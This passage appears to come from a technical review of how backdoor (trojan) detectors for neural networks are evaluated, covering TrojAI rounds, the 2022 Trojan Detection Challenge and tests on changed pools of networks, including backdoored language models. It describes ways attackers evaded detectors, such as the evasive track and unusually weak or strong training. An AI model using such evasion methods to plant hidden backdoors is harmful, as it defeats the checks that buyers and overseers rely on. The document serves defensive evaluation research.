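The time limit also affected which methods could compete. TrojAI raised it from 24 to 36 hours when the third round opened with 288 test networks (*Round 3 is Now Live!*, 2020), which allowed an average of seven and a half minutes per network. A detector as slow as Neural Cleanse was on the face-recognition network with 1,283 labels would have finished fewer than seven networks in 36 hours.

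### Why a third set is needed

A team can learn a little about the hidden test networks from each score it receives. If it keeps the changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it, it will gradually adapt to those particular networks. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent", after the method of climbing a hill by always stepping upwards.

The effect can be large even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true AUC of 0.90, and the test set has 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. Each measured AUC then has a standard error of 0.032. If the results of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.94, but the version that earned it would still average 0.90 on new networks. At two submissions a day, the team would need ten days to submit all 20. A holdout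 set reveals the inflation because the team could not use scores from that set to choose a version.

TrojAI made its first such check in August 2020, when it ran five submissions on the holdout networks. The five were those that had met the first round's target, a cross-entropy below 0.3465. The test results below are from Reese and colleagues.

| Submission | Cross-entropy, test | Cross-entropy, holdout (95% margin) | AUC, holdout |
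|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.303 | 0.281 ± 0.117 | 0.920 |
| IceTorch, earlier version | 0.328 | 0.225 ± 0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, later version | 0.341 | 0.233 ± 0.083 | 0.969 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.343 | 0.414 ± 0.127 | 0.895 |
| trojaicy | 0.346 | 0.399 ± 0.123 | 0.895 |

Three of the five also met the target on the holdout set, and TrojAI concluded that the teams had not collectively over-fitted the test set. The mean cross-entropy supports this, at 0.332 on the test set and 0.310 on the holdout set. The check was weak for any single team, because each set had only 100 networks and the margins of error, around 0.1, could hide considerable over-fitting. Perspecta ranked first on the test set but third on the holdout set.

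### Over-fitting in the fourth round

Reese and colleagues looked more closely at the fourth round, an image classification round from February 2021. They ran the teams' submissions on the training, test and holdout sets and plotted the cross-entropy of successive submissions. A detector that had memorised its training networks would do much better on the training set than on the other two. If a team had adapted to the test set through repeated submissions, its detector would do much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

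The first submission from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did poorly on the training networks and both hidden sets. The next three did very well on the training networks but poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden sets, and it was the first to meet the round's target. Another team, TrinitySRITrojAI, improved gradually, and its last submission also did somewhat worse on the training networks but better on the hidden sets.

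They did not find the second pattern, since test scores were not markedly better than holdout scores. The 12-hour wait between submissions and the larger test set of 288 networks may have helped prevent it. But this was only one round, and the published graphs cover only three team entries.

Results from other rounds are less reassuring. Elsewhere in the final report, Reese and colleagues tabulate test and holdout scores for the better detectors from the first nine rounds. For seven of those rounds, the table includes the submission with the best test score.

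| Round | Task | Networks in each hidden set | Cross-entropy, test | Cross-entropy, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 100 | 0.303 | 0.281 |
| 2 | Image classification | 144 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| 4 | Image classification | 288 | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 504 | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 384 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| 8 | Question answering | 360 | 0.307 | 0.436 |
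| 9 | Three language tasks | 420 | 0.326 | 0.391 |

The cross-entropy was higher on the holdout set than on the test set in five of the seven rounds, and the average difference over all seven was 0.036. Some increase is expected, because the submission with the best test score out of many was usually partly lucky. The fourth round, where the over-fitting study took place, had almost no gap. The eighth had by far the largest, and its five best test submissions all did at least 0.06 worse on the holdout set. These scores could mean either that the teams had adapted to the test set or that the holdout networks happened to be harder. The finding that teams did not over-fit the test set is therefore well supported for the fourth round but not for the language rounds that followed.

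The evaluators also demonstrated, largely by accident, the effect of tuning on the test labels. They combined the better detectors of each round by fitting a second model to their outputs on the test networks, then tried the combination on the holdout networks. In the second round, a linear combination of 12 detectors had a test cross-entropy of 0.267, better than any single detector. On the holdout set it scored 0.716, worse than answering 0.5 for every network. In the third round, the same technique with 17 detectors scored 0.165 on the test set and 0.171 on the holdout set. The evaluators needed the holdout networks to learn that the third-round combination worked and the second-round one was useless.

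### Smaller training sets

The first round gave teams 1,000 labelled networks to learn from and tested them on 100. By April 2021, a round on the sentiment of product reviews gave them 48 and tested them on 480. In some later cases, teams received just one clean and one backdoored network to learn from.

NIST made these cuts on purpose. With a thousand labelled examples, a team can fit a classifier to the peculiarities of one round without finding anything backdoors have in common. Few buyers have any labelled examples of the kind of network they want to check. A single pair of networks is enough to calibrate a general method, but not to train a meta-classifier.

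Huster and colleagues ran into this problem in the ninth round, which supplied 210 training networks across three tasks with three architectures each. Their linear weight classifier needs a separate fit for every combination of task and architecture. That left about 23 networks per fit, and many of the resulting detectors did poorly. After NIST released the round's test networks, they added these to the training data and evaluated the detectors on the holdout networks. The detectors did better with the extra data, averaging an AUC of 0.77 and reaching at least 0.6 for every combination, but these backdoors were still hard to find from the weights.

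### What the leaderboard showed

In later rounds with more training networks per architecture, the linear weight classifier competed well with much more elaborate methods. Huster and colleagues compared it with the best other entry on the leaderboard:

| Round and task | Test networks | Linear classifier, AUC (cross-entropy) | Best rival, AUC (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 (0.26) | 0.96 (0.17) |
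| 11, image classification | 216 | 0.99 (0.10) | 0.96 (0.29) |
| 14, game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.07) |
| 15, question answering | 240 | 0.97 (0.25) | 0.99 (0.34) |
| 16, game-playing agents | 296 | 0.89 (0.69) | 1.00 (0.06) |

They used the same method in every round, whereas their rivals generally tailored theirs to each round. This makes the results in rounds 10, 11, 14 and 15 more impressive than the AUCs alone suggest. In round 16 the classifier was clearly behind. Its AUC of 0.89 was respectable, but its cross-entropy was about the same as if it had always answered 0.5, so its probabilities were badly calibrated. It failed in round 13, where the training and test networks had different triggers.

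Most of the gaps in AUC are small for test sets of this size. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, the difference of 0.03 in round 11 would be about two standard errors and the difference of 0.02 in round 15 about one and a half. Huster and colleagues ran seven configurations of their method on these rounds. The table shows the one they found most reliable, so they may have chosen it partly on the basis of its leaderboard results.

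Trigger inversion was the other main approach. A team at Purdue University used it in 11 rounds between June 2020 and February 2023, with AUCs from 0.90 to 0.96 on tasks ranging from traffic signs to question answering. NIST tried to make each round harder than the last, so detection may have improved even though these scores stayed steady. A version of trigger inversion from Indiana University Bloomington had AUCs of only 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61 in three image rounds, but reached 0.95 on the sentiment of film and product reviews, slightly ahead of Purdue's 0.94. One detector's results are therefore weak evidence about trigger inversion in general.

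### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was part of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, thought that high detection rates on existing attacks could mean either that detectors were good or that the backdoors were easy to find because nobody had tried to hide them. The organisers therefore trained the contest's backdoored networks to resemble clean ones and to react only to the exact trigger.

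The main detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored. They were spread evenly over four standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger was a small patch in half of the backdoored networks and a faint pattern over the whole image in the other half. The organisers split the networks into training, validation and test sets of 1,000 each.

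Unlike TrojAI, the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) let entrants download the hidden sets, run their own detectors and submit predictions, withholding only the labels. Each team could make five submissions a day for the validation set from 19 July to 17 October, but only five in total for the test set, which decided the prizes. The validation set therefore served the same purpose as TrojAI's test set, and the test set served the same purpose as TrojAI's holdout set. Although a team could have made about 450 validation submissions, the 70 teams made only 1,210 submissions across all tracks, an average of 17 each, so most had little chance to learn the labels by trial and error.

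Access to the test networks still gave entrants an advantage that a buyer would lack. They could compare the 1,000 networks with one another to see whether they fell into two groups, or inspect doubtful ones by hand. The organisers banned entrants from training extra networks, to keep the contest fair to teams with less computing power. For enforcement, they relied on entrants' honesty and on checking the winners' code.

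The AUCs on the test set, which the contest gave as percentages, were:

| Detector | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Exness (first place) | 99.98 |
| QCRI (second place) | 99.96 |
| HRI (third place) | 99.5 |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 73.7 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 63.4 |
| ABS (baseline) | 62.9 |

The baselines were well-known detectors of the time. MNTD, the meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues, had averaged 97% on its designers' own pools but fell to 63% in the contest. The drop shows how much a result can depend on who trains the backdoored networks and whether they try to hide the backdoors.

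The difference between first and second place means very little. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, half of the 1,000 test networks were backdoored, which gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a backdoored and a clean network. If the organisers calculated the AUC over the whole test set, the winning score of 99.98% means that about 50 pairs were in the wrong order, compared with about 100 for the second-place score of 99.96%. A single backdoored network ranked below 50 more clean ones would account for the difference. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, which is only rough so close to 1, the standard error of the winning score is about 0.04 percentage points, twice the gap between the two scores. The lead over the baselines, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

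Exness, which had the winning score, got strong results on three of the four datasets by calculating a few summary statistics for each layer's weights and training a simple model on them. Mazeika and colleagues saw this as good news for defenders because it suggests that a backdoor is hard to insert without leaving detectable traces in the weights.

Another possible explanation is that a detector that reads the weights picked up some effect of extra training instead of the backdoor. The organisers made the backdoored networks by training clean networks further, so this could have happened if the clean networks in the contest did not get similar extra training. A team can also build this kind of confounder into its own pool by mistake, and hiding the labels does not protect against it.

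### Finding the target and the trigger

Two further tracks asked for details of the backdoor. Every network in them was backdoored, and entrants knew this.

In the first task, entrants had to name each test network's target label. The best entry, from HRI, was right for 98.6% of the networks, compared with 55.7% for the best baseline, Neural Cleanse.

In the other track, entrants had to predict the location and shape of the trigger patch. The organisers scored answers by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. HRI won again, but its IoU was only 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. If two patches are the same size, an IoU of 28% means that each covers about 44% of the other.

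Entrants could therefore tell almost perfectly whether a network had a backdoor, and usually what the backdoor did, but they could identify the trigger only roughly. This is a limitation for a buyer who has to justify rejecting a network.

### A track for attackers

In the evasive track, entrants tried to evade detectors instead of building them. They received 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and a target label, and had to train and submit one backdoored network per specification. The server checked that the backdoors worked, then ran three detectors on the submitted networks and a hidden set of clean ones. An entry's score was the highest AUC any of the three detectors achieved, so lower was better.

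One of the three detectors was MNTD, which the server trained afresh on each entry. The server used four-fifths of the entry's networks for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this five times. This made the task hard for attackers, because MNTD was trained on networks from their own entry. The other two detectors needed no training. One relied on the networks' accuracy, and the other tested whether random patterns set off the backdoor as well as the real trigger.

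| Backdoored networks | Highest AUC of the three detectors (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard attack (baseline) | 94.1 |
| Organisers' evasive attack (baseline) | 73.9 |
| HRI (third place) | 54.2 |
| NJUST (second place) | 52.6 |
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3 |

MNTD did no better than chance against the three winning entries. Xu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who knew MNTD's exact parameters could evade it. The contest result was stronger because MNTD failed even when the server trained a new one on the attacker's own networks.

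### Why an AUC below 50% is not better evasion

The winning score of 49.3% shows a flaw in the scoring. The organisers treated a lower AUC as always better, but a detector is least informative at 50%. Below that, a defender can do better by reversing the detector's scores, as with MIA on the object-detection pool. This reverses the order of every pair, so an AUC of A becomes 1 − A, and 30% becomes 70%.

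A detector that treats low accuracy as suspicious will rank an attacker's backdoored networks as the safest if they are more accurate than the clean ones. But anyone who knows about this difference can then treat high accuracy as the sign of a backdoor.

Two invented entries show how the flaw could affect the ranking:

| | AUCs of the three detectors (%) | Contest score | Highest AUC if scores can be reversed |
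|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 30, 45, 49 | 49 | 70 |
| Entry 2 | 50, 51, 52 | 52 | 52 |

Entry 1 wins under the contest's rules, although a defender could detect its networks fairly well and Entry 2's networks are much better hidden. Replacing each AUC value A with the larger of A and 1 − A before taking the highest would have fixed this problem.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the rule encouraged entrants to push the two fixed detectors below 50%, but report that all the winning entries still beat the baseline attacks after allowing for reversal. The flaw therefore casts more doubt on the order of the top three, whose scores were within five points of one another, than on the finding that attackers could evade these detectors.

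### The final round

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) ended with a round that tested detectors against an attack entered in the contest. The organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them backdoored with the method of the second-placed NJUST team, and challenged entrants to find the backdoored ones. They released the networks on 31 October, and entrants could submit up to five sets of predictions from 2 to 5 November. The organisers planned to provide no labelled examples and to have entrants use the detectors they had already built.

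| Detector | AUC in the final round (%) |
|---|---|
| Di Tang | 100.00 |
| IUB | 100.00 |
| Exness | 99.7 |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 60.3 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 49.8 |
| ABS (baseline) | 49.0 |

Two of the three baselines had fallen to chance, but two newer detectors separated clean from backdoored networks perfectly. IUB did this with a classifier that treats a network's weights as a long sequence of numbers, like a time series. The attack had removed the signs that the older detectors relied on, but not every difference between the two groups.

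Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors does not guarantee evading new ones. Their result supports this for one attack on one kind of small network. It does not show that defenders generally prevail in the end, because the attackers had trained against three known detectors and the contest ended before they could respond to the new ones. In another round, they might have lowered the AUC again.

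A perfect AUC is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if a team had fixed its threshold beforehand and flagged none of the 500 clean networks, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.6%. All the networks were small digit classifiers, and all the backdoors came from one method. The scores show what was possible in 2022, when the organisers left out language models because nobody had yet studied hard-to-detect backdoors in them.

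### What the organisers decide

In a blind contest, teams cannot tune their detectors on the labels of the final test set, which removes one source of bias almost completely. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than the same score on a pool that the detector's designers built and used throughout development, although the contest organisers still decide what the score measures.

The hidden networks usually come from the same process as the public training networks, with the same tasks, architectures and kinds of trigger. Teams therefore know what kind of networks to expect, which encourages specialised methods. Most winning entries in the 2022 challenge used different approaches for different datasets, and Reese and colleagues say in their review of TrojAI that teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. A tailored detector can do very well on new networks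 of the expected kind but be of little use to a buyer with a different kind. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

Organisers can also make mistakes that affect every team. TrojAI moved on from its second round partly because of concerns about false positives in that round's data. If a clean network had a weakness that looked like a backdoor, a detector lost marks for finding it. Even with secret labels, a team's score then depended partly on how well the organisers had trained their clean networks. The third round used the same design but added adversarial training.

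The evasive track gave entrants the most control over the attack, and it provided the clearest evidence that established detectors could fail. The organisers still fixed the dataset, architecture, triggers and target labels, so entrants could choose only how to train the networks. A real attacker could change all of these things and would not have to submit 200 examples for the detector to learn from.

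## Tests in which the pool of networks is changed

Researchers can test whether a detector works on networks unlike those it was built for by developing it on one pool and scoring it on another that differs in a known respect, such as the trigger, the training settings or the strength of the backdoor.

### How to read a drop in performance

With an original pool A and a changed pool B, a full comparison has four steps:

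1. Fit the detector on part of pool A and fix its threshold.
2. Score the rest of pool A to get a baseline.
3. Score pool B without refitting the detector or moving the threshold.
4. Refit the detector on part of pool B and score the rest of pool B.

Researchers often skip the last step, refitting the detector on the new pool, which makes a drop in AUC hard to interpret. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 on pool A and 0.70 on pool B. If refitting raises the AUC on pool B to 0.94, the original detector had learned something specific to pool A. If refitting raises it only to 0.71, the backdoors in pool B are harder for this method to detect even when it is fitted to that pool.

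Pool B also needs its own clean networks. If researchers train new backdoored networks at a different learning rate but reuse the clean networks from pool A, the learning rate becomes a confounder.

Changing the pool can also change the results at a fixed threshold without changing the AUC. Suppose the backdoored networks' scores fall from about 0.9 in pool A to about 0.4 in pool B, while every clean network stays below 0.3. The AUC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 now detects none of the backdoored networks. A developer could fix this by recalibrating the detector, but a buyer with no labelled networks of the new kind would miss every backdoor.

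### TrojAI's detectors on other rounds

Reese and colleagues ran detectors from TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds on the networks from all three. They chose these rounds because all three involved image classification, and a detector written for one task often can't run on networks built for another. They measured cross-entropy and described the results for the main teams as follows:

| Detectors from | Team | On round 2 networks | On round 3 networks | On round 4 networks |
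|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for several entries | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for some entries | Fair for some entries | Good |

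Reese and colleagues count the broader success of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' later detectors as an achievement of the programme. However, by the fourth round the team had received labelled networks from the second and third rounds, so those networks were familiar. Running an older detector on newer networks is closer to a buyer's situation, and none of the second- or third-round detectors in the table did well on the fourth-round networks. The favourable results also come from the better entries among several, and a buyer would not know which entry to use.

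Part of the drop may be due to poor calibration instead of poor ranking, and without the AUCs a reader cannot separate the two.

The rounds differed in several ways at once, so the comparison also doesn't show which change made the detectors do worse. Reese and colleagues looked for the cause within the fourth round. For each of 14 good detectors, they fitted a decision tree that used 32 properties of the networks to predict when the detector would be right. The choice of architecture or background images changed detection accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The accuracy of the backdoored networks mattered more, and less accurate ones were harder to detect.

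This analysis used about 300 networks, while the properties could combine in some 900 million ways. It can therefore suggest which changes to test, but it can't replace a test that changes one property and holds the rest constant.

### New triggers

In TrojAI's Round 13, on object detection, the training and test networks had different triggers. Huster and colleagues' main linear weight classifier had an AUC of 0.52, and the six other configurations they tried scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The main classifier's cross-entropy was 1.14, much worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving every network a probability of 0.5, so it often assigned a high probability to the wrong label. The best competing detector, which used trigger inversion, had an AUC of 0.93 and a cross-entropy of 0.28.

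Object detection itself was not the obstacle, since the linear classifier had reached 0.96 on the same task in Round 10. A shortage of training networks is also an unlikely explanation, because the classifier reached 0.97 in Round 15 with 120 training networks across three architectures, and Round 13 had 121 across three.

Trigger inversion has an advantage when triggers change because it searches each network from scratch and doesn't need earlier examples of similar triggers. Its settings may still suit some triggers better than others. The 0.93 score comes from a single entry, and no other technique in the round exceeded 0.8.

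Huster and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on their Fashion-MNIST networks. Half of the backdoors used a checkerboard trigger, which makes a small total change to the image, and the rest used a watermark, which changes no single pixel by much. The researchers made two pools, each with half of the clean networks and all the backdoored networks for one trigger, then fitted the classifier on one pool and tested it on the other.

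| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the classifier performed well on the new trigger in three of the four tests, so the traces of poisoning it relied on must have been partly common to both triggers. The poor results without sorting are weak evidence about triggers, because that version did badly on these networks even when the training and test triggers were the same.

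The results on fully connected networks show that transfer between triggers can depend on direction. A classifier trained on networks with checkerboard triggers detected every network with a watermark trigger, but one trained on watermarks was less reliable on checkerboards. Testing only from checkerboards to watermarks would have overstated how well the classifier transfers.

The same method worked after this swap but failed in Round 13. Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to a major change in the distribution of networks, which included more than the new triggers. The Fashion-MNIST networks were also small and shared a dataset and training recipe, so fewer other differences could hide the traces of poisoning. The two results are compatible, but they don't establish how much the networks can change before the classifier fails.

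### Unusual training strength

Attackers also choose how to train a network, and they may train it differently from the networks in a research pool. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure.

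For each task and trigger, networks trained at three strengths were compared. Moderate training used typical settings. In conservative training, the network learned only lightly from the poisoned data, and in aggressive training it learned far more intensively than the backdoor required. The backdoors were confirmed to work at all three strengths.

They tested two trigger inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier based on the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. All three had performed reasonably on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's ninth round:

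| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks passed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% | 0.77 |
| DBS | 69% | 83% | 0.52 |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 100% | 0.69 |

Across two tasks, three triggers and three detectors, conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech networks fell from 100% to 0%.

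The count of 12 is not strong evidence by itself, because at least 12 of the 18 comparisons would come out harder about 12% of the time if each were a coin toss. But PICCOLO already found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review networks, so its results there could hardly get worse. The size of the largest fall also matters more than the count, because an attacker needs only one kind of training that defeats the buyer's detector.

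Conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO, while aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier. Yan and colleagues examined one case and found two reasons why trigger inversion might fail. After conservative training, the real trigger was less effective at producing the target label, so a search could find it and still not recognise it as a backdoor. After aggressive training, inputs close to the trigger provided little information about where it was, so the search had nothing to guide it. Aggressive training also moved the weights well outside the range of the networks used to train the meta-classifier.

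These percentages are detection rates on backdoored networks at each detector's own threshold, not AUCs. A fall from 100% to 0% doesn't prove that the detector's scores had become useless, because the altered backdoored networks may still have scored above clean ones, in which case a lower threshold might have caught them.

The main experiment also lacks a false positive rate for clean networks trained conservatively or aggressively. A detector might flag an aggressively trained clean network because its weights are unusual, just as the fine-tuning detector wrongly flagged clean models trained at a low learning rate. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on backdoored networks with a wider range of training strengths. The clean networks in such a pool would need to vary equally, so that training strength is not confounded with the presence of a backdoor.

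Their study covers one language model and attacks that cause misclassification, and they acknowledge that larger models and other attacks might behave differently. But its main finding fits the wider experience of TrojAI. In their 2026 review, Reese and colleagues say that many detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rates and the number of passes through the training data.

### Weak backdoors

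A backdoor that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker. If each triggered input has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues mention attackers who can expose a network to the trigger repeatedly, or whose target has many users.

Weak backdoors can also be harder to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in 2020 and measured the AUC of their two detectors, one of which used a few real images and the other only random noise:

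| Poisoning rate | Average ASR | AUC, real images | AUC, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The largest drop came below an ASR of 65%. Poisoning rate and ASR changed together in this experiment, so it can't show whether detectors respond to the amount of poisoned data or to how well the backdoor works.

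Differences in poisoning rate can also make papers hard to compare. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used a low rate in its main experiments to make detection as difficult as possible. It reports that all methods generally had higher detection rates at higher poisoning rates, and that the original papers on its baseline detectors had used much higher rates. At 10% poisoning, an existing detector, MMBD, correctly identified 98%, 88%, 78% and 66% of cases for four stealthy attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, and the paper's improved version correctly identified 96%, 96%, 100% and 88%. A reader who compared the low-rate results with those in the original papers might conclude that the older detectors had failed to replicate, when the difference came largely from the attacks.

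TrojAI's evaluators tested weak backdoors using networks that they had trained but left out of the official rounds. In Round 15, which covered question answering, they had accepted a backdoored network only if its F1 score for producing the attacker's answer was above 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for overlapping words. The rejected networks in the test answered ordinary questions well, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for producing the attacker's answer, and none scored above 0.6.

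The evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these networks and the same clean networks as before. The AUC fell for most submissions, but the median drop was less than 0.05. Detectors with a high AUC on the official set were not especially likely to lose more. This is reassuring, because the teams had developed their detectors for much stronger backdoors.

The results were less reassuring in Round 19, which covered large language models. The official networks had an ASR above 95% for every trigger. The evaluators examined 40 others and found 12 that worked well on ordinary inputs but had an ASR below 95% for every trigger. The best entries from four teams had perfect AUCs on the official networks, but their results on those 12 varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

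With only 12 backdoored networks, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.08, however many clean networks there are. The fall from 1.0 is much too large to be sampling error, but the sample is too small to rank the four detectors. The 12 networks were also left over rather than deliberately made to have a low ASR, and an attacker who aimed for a low ASR might produce networks with different properties.

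Filtering a pool for high ASR can therefore inflate a detector's AUC. Suppose half of an attacker's networks have strong backdoors and half have weak ones, and the detector's AUC is 0.99 on the strong ones and 0.82 on the weak ones, as in the 2020 experiment. If the clean networks are the same, the AUC for the full mixture is the average, 0.905. An evaluator who discards every network with a weak backdoor would report 0.99.

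An evaluator still needs to filter out networks whose triggers do nothing, but could keep the other networks with an ASR below 95% and report the AUC separately for different ranges of ASR.

### Natural backdoors

The opposite problem is a clean network that behaves as if it had a backdoor. Networks learn whatever patterns help them predict the labels in their training data, including misleading ones. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. If schools in the training images often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, the network might label any site with a pitch as a school. An army could disguise a base by building a pitch there, and the pitch would work like a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the training.

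Researchers often call this a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies an attacker.

To look for such networks, the evaluators took each team's best detector from a round and counted how many of them classified each clean network correctly. They marked a clean network as a candidate if at least half of the detectors got it wrong. The share varied a good deal:

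| Round | Candidates | Clean networks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| 3 | 11 | 144 | 8% |
| 4 | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| 5 | 36 | 252 | 14% |
| 6 | 16 | 240 | 7% |
| 7 | 8 | 192 | 4% |
| 8 | 7 | 180 | 4% |
| 9 | 22 | 216 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 72 | 11% |
| 11 | 1 | 108 | 1% |
| 12 | 2 | 60 | 3% |

In total, 126 of 1,730 clean networks, or about 7%, were candidates. This figure counts networks that several detectors classified as backdoored. It is not an estimate of how common natural backdoors are, because the detectors could have shared a flaw that produced these classifications, and because any natural backdoor they all missed is not counted.

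The evaluators then checked whether the candidates had unusual training settings by comparing them with 10,000 random groups of the same number of clean networks. In the fourth round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher for candidates. Testing many settings could produce one such result by chance, but the same link appeared in the fifth round. This is awkward because TrojAI had introduced adversarial training partly to reduce false positives. In the fifth round, half of the candidates had also been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Either those reviews encouraged misleading patterns or the detectors performed poorly on networks trained on them.

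### Do clean networks have effective triggers?

The evaluators tested behaviour directly by searching for patches that would make the Round 11 traffic-sign networks misclassify images. They tried patches of three sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and ran each attack five times per network. Small patches on the sign most closely matched the triggers in that round.

Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored networks. With small patches on the sign, however, some attacks succeeded unusually often on backdoored networks. Among the attacks that started from a class with a planted trigger and had an attack success rate above 80%, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Many of the patches also looked like the trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor.

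After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored networks gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on the sign had an ASR above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs were generally less effective than patches found by the search. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities were milder than planted backdoors and did not appear to distort TrojAI's scores.

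The conclusion is reasonable for Round 11, but only one of that round's 108 clean networks was a candidate, the lowest share of any round. With false positives so rare, the experiment could hardly show whether natural vulnerabilities cause them. Round 5 networks, with 36 candidates, would have been a harder test, although they process text and would need a different search.

In a further exploratory study, Reese and colleagues looked for natural vulnerabilities without using patches or detectors. They trained a network on over a million satellite images and compared its error rates under different conditions, such as time of day, cloud cover and location. For images of one class, suppose m of n are misclassified under one condition and m′ of n′ under another. The score is

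S = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

where p = m/n and p′ = m′/n′ are the two error rates, and p* = (m + m′)/(n + n′) is the rate for both groups together. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had a very different error rate from the rest, with a score 14.3 away from zero.

The score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so a high score does not necessarily mean a serious vulnerability. Error rates of 33% and 30% give a score of 4.6 with 10,000 images in each group, but only 0.46 with 100. The researchers also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, though this selection cannot explain a score as high as 14. They proposed checking whether networks with high scores cause more false positives, which would link natural vulnerabilities to detector errors more directly.

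Reese and colleagues define natural trojans in large language models as harmful behaviour that a model learns from ordinary training data. But their experiments examine only how models respond to planted triggers, in one case comparing two poisoned models with a clean one, so they do not estimate how common natural trojans are.

### False positive or correct warning?

If a detector flags a network that has an effective trigger but that nobody attacked, this counts as a false positive when networks are labeled, as they usually are, by what the researchers did to them. Zhang and colleagues attributed some of their detector's false positives on networks from TrojAI's third round to natural trojans. They suspected that others came from "fake" benign models, because these models' responses were almost identical to those of backdoored networks. They had not yet found a hidden difference between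 these models and backdoored networks.

Reese and colleagues defend the existing labels on the grounds that planted triggers are much more reliable than natural ones. But they warn that an attacker could exploit a natural vulnerability, and that even a moderately effective one may be a concern. The better label depends on what the buyer wants to know. Someone investigating a supplier for sabotage needs to know whether anyone tampered with the network, while a carmaker choosing a traffic-sign classifier should reject any network with an effective trigger, whatever its origin.

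Relabelling even a few networks can greatly change the AUC. Suppose a pool has ten backdoored and ten clean networks. One clean network scores above all ten backdoored ones, and a second scores above six of them. Of the other eight clean networks, four score above only the lowest-scoring backdoored network, and four score below all ten. Then 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 of the 100 pairs of clean and backdoored networks are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.80.

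| Treatment of the two high-scoring clean networks | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as clean | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Remove them from the test | 76 of 80 | 0.95 |
| Count them as backdoored | 92 of 96 | 0.96 |

The detector and its scores are the same in all three rows. If separate tests show that both networks have effective triggers, 0.96 is a fair measure of how well the detector finds dangerous networks, and 0.80 is a fair measure of how well it finds sabotaged ones.

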